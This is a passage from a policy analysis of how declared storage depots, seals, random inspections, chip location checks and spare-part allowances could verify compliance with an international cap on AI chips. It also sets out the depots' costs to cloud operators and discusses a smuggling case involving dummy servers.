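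For the same reason, a depot's distance from high-voltage power may matter more than its distance from a data center. A warehouse 300 kilometers from the nearest data center but next to a large substation could be turned into a data center. A warehouse only 20 kilometers away, at the end of a rural power line, would add less than an hour of driving, but it would be much harder to run the chips there.

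## Would declared depots make hidden or moved chips easier to detect?

Declared depots would make it much easier to notice that stored chips had left. They would do little to help anyone find chips a state never declared, though such chips would be easier to treat as a violation once found. Most of the benefit would come from seals, cameras and a gate with hardly any traffic, and very little from the depot's distance to the nearest data center.

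### From missiles to chips

Under START, keeping an item outside the listed sites is a violation in itself. That rule works as well legally for chips as for missiles, but someone has to find the chip first. New START's inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had listed at some point. To watch the rest of the country, each government relied on its national technical means (its own monitoring tools, such as satellites). Those tools suit missiles, which are many meters long and need special vehicles. A server with four AI chips fits in the back of a car, and satellites can't see it once it is indoors.

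There are also far more chips than missiles, and most chips outside data halls are there for ordinary reasons. If an inspector finds 500 chips in a shipping container, they are probably a routine delivery. Without a list of serial numbers showing where each chip should be, the principle would mostly lead to disputes over paperwork.

Missiles belonged to governments, so if one was found outside its declared location, the government had almost certainly moved it. Companies own most AI chips, and a company or a thief could move some without the government knowing. Chips found outside a declared depot would therefore show that somebody had broken the rule, but not that the government had ordered it. An agreement could give the government a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to return the chips to a depot and explain what had happened. A government that had ordered the move could also use this period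 to avoid blame, though probably not often.

Satellites reveal very little about stored chips, so information from people would matter more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking known data centers. Three of the six main methods it proposes are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work, while satellite images are only a supplement. It considers whistleblower programs ready to use but of uncertain value, because their value depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

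A location rule would make those people's evidence easier to use. A forklift driver may not know whether a training run exceeds a legal limit, but can easily report crates of AI servers in a former furniture warehouse. The tip helps only if inspectors are allowed to visit the warehouse, so the rule would need to include a right to inspect undeclared sites on request.

### One rack's journey into a depot

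The best time to examine one of the example's 1,389 racks is before it leaves the data hall, while it still has power. Inspectors can then count its 18 servers and 72 chips and check each chip's identity. Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can sign a report on their condition with a certificate built into the device, which an empty casing could not do. The other parties would have to trust Nvidia's certificates, and China might not.

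The owner then declares the serial numbers of the rack, its servers and its chips, and says where the rack is going. For the whole cluster, the list would cover 100,000 chips in about 25,000 servers. A company with billions of dollars of equipment presumably has such a list already.

Next, the inspectors seal the rack. A seal shows that someone has opened a door, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. Seals have to cover every panel through which someone could remove a server, including those at the back and sides. Inspectors should bring their own seals and photograph each one, because an owner who could buy identical seals could replace a broken one.

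A truck takes perhaps 13 racks to the depot, where inspectors check the racks that arrive against the list of those that left. If only 12 arrive, or a seal has broken on the way, they know within a day or two which serial numbers to ask about.

At the depot, cameras cover the doors and loading bays, and gate staff check every vehicle entering or leaving. Checking arrivals is as important as checking departures because an owner who wants to remove a real rack without leaving a gap must first bring in a fake one. A complete rack would be hard to sneak out, but two people could carry a single server to a van, so the staff would have to look inside vans too.

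How quickly the pictures reach the other parties matters more than the number of cameras. In the earlier model with a ready hall and one day's travel, the owner finishes rebuilding the cluster after 29 days. An inspector who collected the recordings once a month might not notice until day 30, when the cluster was already rebuilt.

An owner could also cut the power to the cameras, so the agreement should treat an unexplained gap of more than a few hours as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as itself a breach. The other parties can also presume that the party refusing is hiding a worse breach, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.

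Inspectors also visit at short notice and open some of the racks, which they choose by random number after arriving so the owner can't know which ones to prepare. They check each seal, count the servers, read the serial numbers, and run one server on a test bench long enough to read its chips' IDs. A bench with about 10 kilowatts of power and its own cooling could run one four-chip server at a time, which is too little to train a large model.

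When a rack leaves for repair or returns to permitted service, the steps run in reverse. The depot takes it off the list only after another declared site confirms its arrival.

Much of this would also work in a locked room at a data center, but removals would be easier to notice at a depot because hardly anything should leave one. If 2 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster needed repair each year (an illustrative figure), five or six chips would leave the data center on an average day, along with pumps, cables and contractors' vans. Other governments would also know the depot's address and could point satellites at its yard, where 107 trucks in one night would look suspicious.

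Inspectors could also look more closely in a depot. Stored chips run no models, so once the operator had removed the data drives, inspectors could open any rack without seeing trade secrets. The need to protect those secrets is a serious obstacle to inspecting chips in use. A separate building 500 meters from the hall, with its own gate, would have all these advantages.

### How many racks would inspectors have to open?

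If a depot should hold *N* racks, *k* of them are missing or fake, and inspectors check *n* at random, their probability of finding at least one bad rack is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that every rack in the sample happens to be good. For the example's 1,389 racks, the formula gives these results:

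| Missing or fake racks | Chips they should contain | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 139 (10%) | 10,008 | 22 |
| 70 (5%) | 5,040 | 44 |
| 14 (1%) | 1,008 | 210 |
| 1 | 72 | 1,251 |

At half an hour per rack, one team could make 22 checks in 11 hours, but 210 checks would take about 13 eight-hour days. If 14 racks were missing, a monthly visit with 22 checks would have a 20 percent chance of discovering that one was missing. Eleven visits would raise that chance to just over 90 percent, but by then the racks might have been gone for most of a year.

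Whether a 1 percent loss matters depends partly on how many depots there are. One depot would lose 1,008 chips, or 14 racks, which is well short of the groups of around 5,000 that Scher and Thiergart worry about, but ten depots that each lost 1 percent would lose about 10,000 in total.

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of bad racks and hardly at all on the total. Ten depots of this size would hold 13,890 racks, and 226 checks spread at random across all of them would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss. Inspectors would need to be able to reach any of the ten depots at short notice. This gets harder as the number of sites grows, which is why START capped storage sites.

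An owner who wanted to remove chips quietly would do best to take whole racks. Taking the same 1,008 chips as single servers from 252 different racks would leave 18 percent of the racks incomplete, and inspectors would need to check only 12 racks to have a 90 percent chance of finding an incomplete one.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a bad rack when they check it. If they recognize only half of the bad racks they check, finding a 10 percent loss takes about 45 checks instead of 22. If they only read the labels, and the bad racks have genuine labels, they won't find the loss however many racks they check.

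Sampling mainly guards against the gradual removal or substitution of chips. If the owner empties the whole depot in one night, the cameras should show it long before anyone opens a rack.

### The dummy servers

A US criminal case suggests how an owner might defeat a check of stored equipment. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

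The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the equipment. According to the charges, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones. One of these places was a rented warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. Prosecutors say the group later used some of the same replicas to try to pass an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

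That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His case has yet to go to trial. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

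If the allegations are accurate, an auditor who counted labeled boxes would have found nothing wrong, but switching on one of the dummies would have shown that it was fake. The auditors also came months after the deliveries, which left ample time to replace the stock with dummies. At a depot with gate checks, thousands of dummies would have had to pass a camera or an inspector on the way in.

The warehouse had surveillance cameras, and prosecutors have published stills that they say show Sun and the broker working on the dummies. Such a recording is good evidence in court, but it can warn other governments only if they see it in time.

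The servers that the Southeast Asian company bought cost about 30 percent as much as the example's 100,000 chips, so the alleged deception was close to the scale of a depot. A state could probably make better dummies than private smugglers could, perhaps with a few working chips in each. Inspectors would then have to test servers chosen at random from the rack.

Other prosecutions have less to do with storage. U.S. authorities seized more than $50 million of GPUs bound for China and other restricted places in Operation Gatekeeper, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and two businessmen face charges. Prosecutors also charged a California man around the start of October with sending $300 million of AI servers to China,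 according to Constantin.

### Why can't a stored chip report where it is?

Remote location checks need a chip that is switched on. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world contact the chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

*R* = *ct*/2

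where *c* is about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A two-millisecond reply puts the chip within 300 kilometers. To prove that it is within 100 kilometers, the reply has to arrive in about two-thirds of a millisecond, and cables and processing can easily use up more than that. The method could often show which country a chip was in. It would struggle to tell a depot from a data center 100 kilometers away unless a trusted server stood close to one of them.

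The chip signs its replies with a private key. Scher and Thiergart say the main security issue is protecting this key, because anyone who extracted it could use another machine to answer in the chip's place.

Inspectors would get no response from a chip in a crate or from one that a state had moved to a secret hall and kept off outside networks. If a chip on the withdrawn list did respond from somewhere other than a test bench, that would prove a violation, but a careful violator would never connect it to an outside network.

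A battery-powered tag on the crate could report its position without power from the rack. US authorities have secretly put trackers in some chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Such a tag would work well for a two-day truck journey, but over several years in a depot, somebody could take the rack and leave the tag behind. The tag would therefore have to be part of a seal that inspectors checked.

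#### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate bill, and there is a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Both bills date from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government up to a year after enactment to start requiring a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. Periodic on-site audits would satisfy the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements by companies and location signals, or pings, that a chip would send when it came online.

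Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a buyer could move incriminating equipment out before the auditors came. The dummy-server allegations suggest that a buyer could also bring equipment in before an inspection. A depot rule with inspections every January would have the same flaw.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Legislators have been considering it for the annual defense bill. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It isn't clear whether the Chip Security Act is one of them.

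Even if it passes, the committee's version would cover only chips that are sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. Most AI computing power is in the United States, so the law would give other governments no information about most of the chips they would want to see in depots.

#### Manufacturers' software

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America took his account from *MIT Technology Review*.

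Nvidia already offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on each machine, which sends data on power, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud. They can then see their chips grouped by site. On the newest models, the service also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

Nvidia's launch post doesn't describe any proof of location. *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, from Tom's Hardware, says the company had not formally confirmed that its software could locate a chip, but Newsroom America says Nvidia did confirm to Reuters that the tool could indicate the country. Nvidia describes the software as optional, so an owner with something to hide could choose not to install it. The software also needs a running machine, so in a depot it would work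 only on chips running at the test bench.

### Chips in transit, in repair or idle

Chips on a truck are not at any listed site, so the agreement has to allow transport without letting trucks become storage. Besides a short time limit, it could require a list of the chips' serial numbers before the truck leaves and a tracker on board. An overdue truck would then count as a violation until its chips were found.

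Repair shops may be the easiest places to hide working chips, because their staff have good reason to keep chips, tools and a power supply together. An inspector who finds 14 racks missing from a depot may be told that they are all in repair. Inspectors would need same-day access to the shop, and the agreement would need to limit how many chips could be there and for how long, as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces did for tanks. Technicians also swap parts between machines, so a mismatched serial number may be an honest mistake. Requiring owners to report each swap within a few days would leave fewer such mistakes to investigate.

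Chips that are plugged in but switched off count as installed. Inspectors could argue for days about cases between installed and stored, such as a rack that stands in the hall without coolant or a network connection. A cruder rule would avoid these arguments by counting every chip in the hall against the cap, connected or not, apart from the on-site allowance. New racks would then count from the day they arrived, so an operator close to its cap would have to time deliveries carefully.

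### Chips that nobody declared

A depot inspection can show that the declared chips are where they should be, but not that every chip was declared. The undeclared stock could be large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 260 times the computing power of 14 of the example's racks. Once inspectors could reliably detect a 10 percent loss from the depots, they might do better to spend their remaining time looking for undeclared chips than trying to detect losses as small as 1 percent.

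Supply records offer one way to look:

undeclared chips = chips supplied − (installed + stored + in transit or repair + destroyed)

Suppose chip designers supplied a country with a million chips and the country's declarations account for 940,000. The other 60,000 could be in a secret hall, in another country, or in a scrapyard that kept no records. If the supply figure could be wrong by 10 percent, the gap might not exist.

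Serial numbers identify which 60,000 chips make up the gap. The manufacturer can say who bought each one, and investigators can start with those buyers. Chips smuggled into a country would show up as missing from the country that was meant to have them, if that country had also joined the agreement.

But old sales records will be incomplete, and the trade keeps changing. Epoch AI recounts that one analysis in late 2023 estimated that smuggling into China was fairly low, but journalists found widespread evidence of it in 2024. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Chips that a state makes for itself leave no foreign sales record, so the other parties would need access to its factories.

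Depots would make a partial inventory more useful. If every declared chip is under seal or in a known hall, a state caught with a crate of chips elsewhere can't plausibly say it was moving part of its declared reserve. Investigators would know the chips came from outside the declared stock and could ask who sold them.

Depots could also help a state hide chips if the checks on arrival were poor. The state could keep the real chips and send dummies to the depot under their serial numbers. The inventory would look complete, and the other parties might be more confident than they would be without a depot. Testing the chips before they leave the data hall is the best protection against this, because later inspections would only confirm that the same sealed racks were still there.

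If a state broke out of the agreement using only undeclared chips, the depot cameras would show nothing unusual. The first visible sign might be heat and power use at the hall where the chips were already running.

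## What would a depot rule cost cloud operators?

The cost depends on which chips the rule covers. For 100,000 chips withdrawn under a cap, a depot would cost roughly $35 million in the first year, while leaving the chips idle costs about $1.3 billion a year wherever they are stored. Repairs would continue much as they do now if each data center could keep spares equal to about 0.5 percent of its running chips and get more within a few days. The rule would become expensive if new chips also had to pass through a depot, because each week of delay could cost the owner of 100,000 chips about $50 million in lost rent.

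### How often do chips fail?

The best-known failure rate comes from the 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta counted 419 unplanned interruptions, and Lockwood's notes on supercomputer reliability list 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults are equal to 1.3 percent of the number of chips. At that rate, the yearly figure would be about 9 percent, which is the number Tom's Hardware popularized.

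Meta has since published a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs' memory and processors caused 31.5 percent of the interruptions. At eight GPUs per server, that is 3.3 faults a year for every 100 chips. Meta credits part of the improvement to fixing specific faults and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs.

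However, the same paper estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the smaller job's rate would suggest. If chips caused the same share of these failures, their annual failure rate would again be about 9 percent. That makes 9 percent still a sensible figure for cautious planning, although 3.3 percent is the best recent measurement.

Both rates count interruptions, and many interrupted chips need no replacement. *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy* (2026), a post from the cloud company Modal, puts critical errors at one per H100 every 50 days. At that rate, the example's 100,000 chips would have 2,000 critical errors a day. The post adds that only a minority seem to be permanent hardware faults, and that many chips just need a restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes an error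 in the University of Illinois' Delta supercomputer that put a server out of use for 23 hours and ended with a reboot.

IBM's experience suggests that a fair number of faults need parts or outside help. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of these failures require repair by the vendor. If the rates are percentages of eight-chip servers, and each failure involves one faulty chip, then 3 to 7.5 percent of chips fail in a year.

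Some servers fail repeatedly. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, found that the timing of a GPU failure is mostly too random to predict, but past failures are a good guide to which servers are at risk. The 5 percent of servers their method ranked riskiest had 64 percent of later failures, compared with 21 percent for the ranking already in use. An operator with such a list could order replacements from a depot before it needed them.

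Failure rates can also be much higher than any of these. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of about 30 percent a year, taken from a study of 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. Many of Titan's early GPUs failed much earlier than expected, and their replacements lasted longer. Cooling also mattered. Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled positions survived for three years.

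### Spares in the hall and spares on the shelf

A hot spare is an installed server, switched on and ready to take over when another fails, while a cold spare is kept on a shelf and has to be installed first. Large training jobs depend on hot spares because one failed server can stop thousands of others. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the wait for a cold replacement is typically hours or days. The best cloud providers told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers as hot spares.

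Operators can keep spare servers at several levels of readiness. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator from Meta and the University of British Columbia, describes a training job that needs 4,096 servers and starts with 16 extra. When a server fails, one of the extras takes its place, so nobody has to reschedule the job. The next level is idle servers kept ready for the next restart, and the last is a pool of servers that do other work until the training job needs them.

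Racks of 72 chips need more hot spares than single servers do. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives Meta's planning figures for racks with 36 trays of two GPUs each. A tray (a removable server within the rack) has a fault every 20,000 hours on average, the rack's shared parts have one every 10,000 hours, and a repair takes 24 hours. Some part of a rack therefore fails about every 22 days. If one bad tray makes the whole rack useless to the job, about 4 percent of racks are out at any time. Meta calculates that 8.6 percent of racks need to be spare. Reserving eight chips inside every rack instead sets aside 11.1 percent of the chips but cuts the number of spare racks to 1.4 percent.

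A depot rule would not have to cover any of these spares, since they are installed and would count toward a cap on running chips. An operator with a cap of 100,000 chips and 5 percent hot spares would have 95,000 chips doing its main work. If the agreement exempted hot spares from the cap, the operator could install 5,000 more chips and put them to work in minutes.

The shelf only has to replace parts that have broken, which takes far fewer chips than the spare capacity in some published estimates. Those estimates look far too large for a 0.5 percent allowance, but the buffers they describe are mostly installed machines that cover for others during an outage. Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than their work requires. That excess would fall to about a quarter of its size if availability rose from 99.5 to 99.9 percent. Prabhudev and Ketkar say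 in a Google Cloud post, *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, that companies can end up buying 10 to 20 percent more hardware than they need.

### How many spares does a site need on the shelf?

A site needs enough spares to last until the next delivery. Let *N* be the number of chips, *a* the share that fail in a year, and *L* the resupply time in days. The average number of failures before a replacement arrives is

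*μ* = *NaL*/365

If failures are independent, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events. The site should hold the smallest number of spares, *s*, that covers the failures with 99 percent probability:

Σ e<sup>−*μ*</sup>*μ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*! ≥ 0.99, summed from *k* = 0 to *s*

With 100,000 chips, a 9 percent failure rate and one-day resupply, the average is 24.7 failures and the site needs 37 spares.

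| Resupply time | Spares needed at 3.3% a year | Spares needed at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 | 37 |
| 14 days | 153 | 389 |
| 30 days | 310 | 804 |

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, plans its hot spares in much the same way. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company sets the number at the 99th percentile of simultaneous machine failures. That gives four backup machines for a job on 1,024 machines, or 0.4 percent.

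The table's figures are for replacing single chips. In a GB200 rack, a technician would more likely replace a whole tray, which holds four GPUs according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The 37 spares would then be 37 trays holding 148 chips, and the 389 would be 389 trays holding 1,556 chips. A technician may also replace a tray because of a bad drive or network card. Hardware problems of all kinds caused 78 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, or 8.2 interruptions a year for every 100 chips, so the 9 percent column is the better guide for trays.

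Failures are not always independent, either. RDP, a vendor of AI servers, warns that several parts failing in one rack may point to bad power, poor cooling or rough handling. If failures always came in groups of five, a site with the same average failure rate would need 55 spares instead of 37 with one-day resupply, and 445 instead of 389 with 14-day resupply. ByteDance also plans for a network switch fault that disables 32 machines at once, although the repair would require a new switch, not 32 machines' worth of chips.

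### Is 0.5 percent the right allowance?

An allowance of 0.5 percent would let the example's data center keep 500 spare chips, or 125 trays. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the depot can deliver:

| Share of chips failing in a year | Longest resupply time that 125 trays would cover |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 11 days |
| 9% | 4 days |
| 30% (as on Titan) | 1 day |

A truck can reach most depots within a day, so distance would rarely delay repairs, but notice requirements could. The MIRI draft would require 14 days of notice before chips are moved, so a replacement would take about 15 days to arrive. With that delay, a site with a 9 percent failure rate would need about 1,660 spare chips in trays. Repair deliveries should therefore have standing permission, with each one reported as it leaves.

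Running short of spare trays would be costly. If 100 racks each lacked one tray and a job couldn't use incomplete racks, 7,200 chips would sit idle for lack of 400.

Some operators already wait longer than this for parts. In the cluster that *SIGMA* describes, repair times depended mainly on when an outside company could service the accelerators, and users reserved backup capacity. RDP advises buyers in India to negotiate for replacements from a spare-parts depot inside the country, since a tray sent across a border for repair can be gone for weeks. A declared depot with thousands of withdrawn chips of the same model could supply spares faster. Each spare would replace a dead chip, so the number of chips running would stay the same.

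The same 500 chips would fill only seven racks, so they would be of little use for a breakout, much as the few spares START allowed at a silo base could not refill most of its silos. But the allowance should be a share of the chips running in a hall, not of the hall's capacity. Otherwise, an operator could send all of a hall's chips to a depot and still keep 500 chips next to the empty places.

The spares allowed at each site add up across a country. At 0.5 percent, a state running a million chips could have 5,000 spares, and Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of that size. The 20 million chips shipped by late 2025 would allow 100,000 spares, as many chips as in the example cluster. To use its spares together, a state would have to collect trays from many sites and find an empty hall for them, leaving those sites without spares.

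False repair claims could supply more chips than the allowance itself. A site with 100,000 chips that claimed a 9 percent annual failure rate would receive 9,000 replacements a year. If the true rate were 3.3 percent, the operator could keep 5,700 extra chips, enough for 79 racks. The depot should therefore exchange chips one for one. To avoid delaying repairs, it would send the replacement first and give the site a few days to return the failed part with the matching serial number. Inspectors could test some of the returned parts to check that they had failed.

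### New chips on their way to a hall

New racks usually go from the factory to the data center that will use them. If a depot rule made them stop on the way, the owner would lose rent for as long as the stop delayed installation. With *N* chips, a rental price of *p* per chip-hour and a share *u* of hours sold, the lost revenue per week is

*R* = 168*Npu*

The right price is hard to choose because clouds charge very different amounts for the same chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) listed an eight-GPU H100 server without a long commitment at $55.04 an hour from Amazon and $88.49 from Google in September 2026, or $6.88 and $11.06 per chip. Amazon charges $5.97 per chip for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* gives a much lower market rate of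 $2.35. An owner of 100,000 chips would probably rent out most of them on long contracts, at well below the hourly list price.

The example uses GB200s, which are newer than H100s. In July 2026 IntuitionLabs put the rent for a B200, the GPU inside a GB200, at $2.12 to $6.04 an hour, depending on the provider and the length of the contract. Renting a full GB200 rack cost $10.50 to $27 per chip-hour. The table assumes that the owner rents out the chips 80 percent of the time.

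| Price per chip-hour | Revenue lost per week of delay |
|---|---|
| $2.12 (lowest B200 price) | $28 million |
| $4.00 (assumed typical price) | $54 million |
| $6.04 (highest B200 price) | $81 million |
| $10.50 (lowest GB200 rack price) | $141 million |

At $4, one day of delay costs $7.7 million, and 30 days cost $230 million.

The real loss would be somewhat smaller. A chip that isn't running uses no electricity, which would save about $2 million a week at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. The owner may also run the chips for an extra week at the end of their lives, although they will probably rent for less by then. Estimating the loss from costs gives a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that a large GB200 data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt to own and run, so the example's 190 megawatts would cost about $31 million a week.

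This year's estimated sales of 33 million H100-equivalents equal 132 clusters like the one in the example. If each of those chips lost a week of use, owners across the industry would forgo about $7 billion. The true figure would be lower, because many new chips would sit idle anyway for lack of electricity.

A detour through a depot seems to offer little benefit for that money, because the owner of a new chip is allowed to install it and the depot would only delay that. Instead, the factory could report each rack's serial numbers when it ships, and the data center could confirm that the rack arrived. A notice period would cost little if it ran while the factory was still building the racks. It would become expensive if delivery dates changed often and each change restarted the notice period, or if an official was slow to approve a shipment already on a truck.

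### Storing chips withdrawn under a cap

An operator that withdraws chips under a cap loses the income from them wherever it stores them, so the depot rule adds only the extra cost of moving and guarding them. Comparing the two costs requires a price for the hardware. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) puts a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. At the lower price, the example's 1,389 racks would cost about $4.3 billion. The $8.3 billion mentioned earlier also covers the data center around them.

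Few public prices exist for guarded storage of AI racks, so the depot costs below are deliberately high but plausible assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **From idleness** | | |
| Depreciation | Five-year life | $860 million a year |
| Tied-up capital | 10% a year | $430 million a year |
| **From the move to a depot** | | |
| Draining and crating | 40 hours per rack at $100 an hour | $5.6 million once |
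| Trucks | 107 loads at $10,000 | $1.1 million once |
| Damage | One rack in 200 lost | $22 million once |
| **From running the depot** | | |
| Space | 5,000 square meters at $200 | $1 million a year |
| Guards | 25 people at $80,000 | $2 million a year |
| Inspection | 10 people at $250,000 | $2.5 million a year |

The depot costs come to about $34 million in the first year and $5.5 million in each later year. The first-year figure is less than 3 percent of the cost of leaving the racks idle, and tripling it would raise that share to only 8 percent. Bringing the racks back would cost roughly as much as moving them to the depot.

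Damage is the largest cost and the least certain. A rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, according to Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, and has a higher center of gravity than an ordinary server rack. Patel and Nishball report that the copper connections between a GB200 rack's chips were unreliable even after extensive testing, so a rough journey could cause faults that nobody notices until the rack is running again. If one rack in 50 were lost, damage would cost about $86 million.

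Some of these costs would arise without a depot rule. An owner that moved its racks to the warehouse across the car park would still have to drain and crate them, and would want guards. For that owner, the rule would add only the cost of the trucks, the inspectors and part of the damage. An owner that would otherwise unplug the racks and leave them in the hall would bear the whole $34 million because of the rule.

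Running a depot would probably be manageable, since similar facilities already exist. Server vendors keep depots of spare parts ready to send. Bonded warehouses hold imported goods under customs control until the owner pays the duty, so their operators already record every crate and release it only with official approval. The usual charges at such facilities probably understate what a chip depot would cost, since few of them store goods worth $4 billion or let in foreign inspectors.

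Depreciation is the most disputed figure in the cost of leaving chips idle. Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, a change it expected to cut one year's operating income by about $700 million. The chief executive of Scaleway, a smaller cloud company, assumes three years, according to the same ARPU account. A three-year life would raise the example's depreciation to about $1.4 billion a year. As evidence for a longer life, Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by Amazon's cloud chief that the company had never retired a server with the A100, a chip from 2020.

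Rents don't fall steadily with age either. Rallies reports that the H100's rent rose by nearly 40 percent between October and the following spring, when newer chips were already on sale. But the difference in rent between old and new chips can grow even while both are in demand. Tunguz, an investor, found that a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more to rent than the older H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more the next April. An agreement that also slowed the production of new chips would reduce the cost of leaving chips idle.

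### Small operators

A percentage allowance suits large sites better than small ones, because small numbers of failures vary more from week to week. The next table uses the 9 percent failure rate and four-chip trays.

| Chips at the site | Spare chips for one-day resupply | Spare chips for 14-day resupply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| 10,000 | 28 (0.28%) | 196 (2.0%) |
| 100,000 | 148 (0.15%) | 1,556 (1.6%) |

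An allowance of 0.5 percent would give a site with 1,000 chips five spares, enough to fill one four-chip tray with one chip left over. The site needs at least two trays, even if the depot can deliver the next day. The rule could set a minimum allowance of two trays per site, but a much larger minimum would be risky. If a thousand such sites could each keep eight trays, they would hold 32,000 spare chips, compared with 5,000 under the percentage.

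Small operators could also share a depot. If resupply takes 14 days, ten sites with 1,000 chips each need eight spare trays per site, or 80 in total. A shared depot would need only 49, because the sites are unlikely to have unusually many failures at the same time. If the depot could deliver within a day, each site could manage with two spare trays of its own. A depot rule that came with a shared depot this close might leave small operators with better repair service than they have now.

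Delays to new chips would hurt small cloud companies more than large ones. SemiAnalysis noted in 2024 that the big cloud companies have the lowest cost of capital, followed by the large specialist AI clouds and then the newer ones. Suppose a large company expects its chips to last five years and counts on a 10 percent return, while a small one expects three years and 15 percent. Each week a chip sits idle would then cost the large company about $250 and the small one about $400.

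A small cloud may also be much less able to withstand a late delivery. To start, it generally needs a customer, a lender and a data center provider at the same time, and according to SemiAnalysis, each tends to want proof of the others before committing. A month's delay at a depot could leave the cloud paying interest and rent before its customer pays anything. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips would lose more money in total but could move its customers to other machines.

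Inspection also has a fixed cost, because a team has to travel just as far to a site with 14 racks as to one with 1,389. Exempting small sites would save money, but several of them could together supply chips for one large training run. If small sites sent their withdrawn chips to a shared depot, inspectors could check many owners' chips in one visit.

### Contracts and trade secrets

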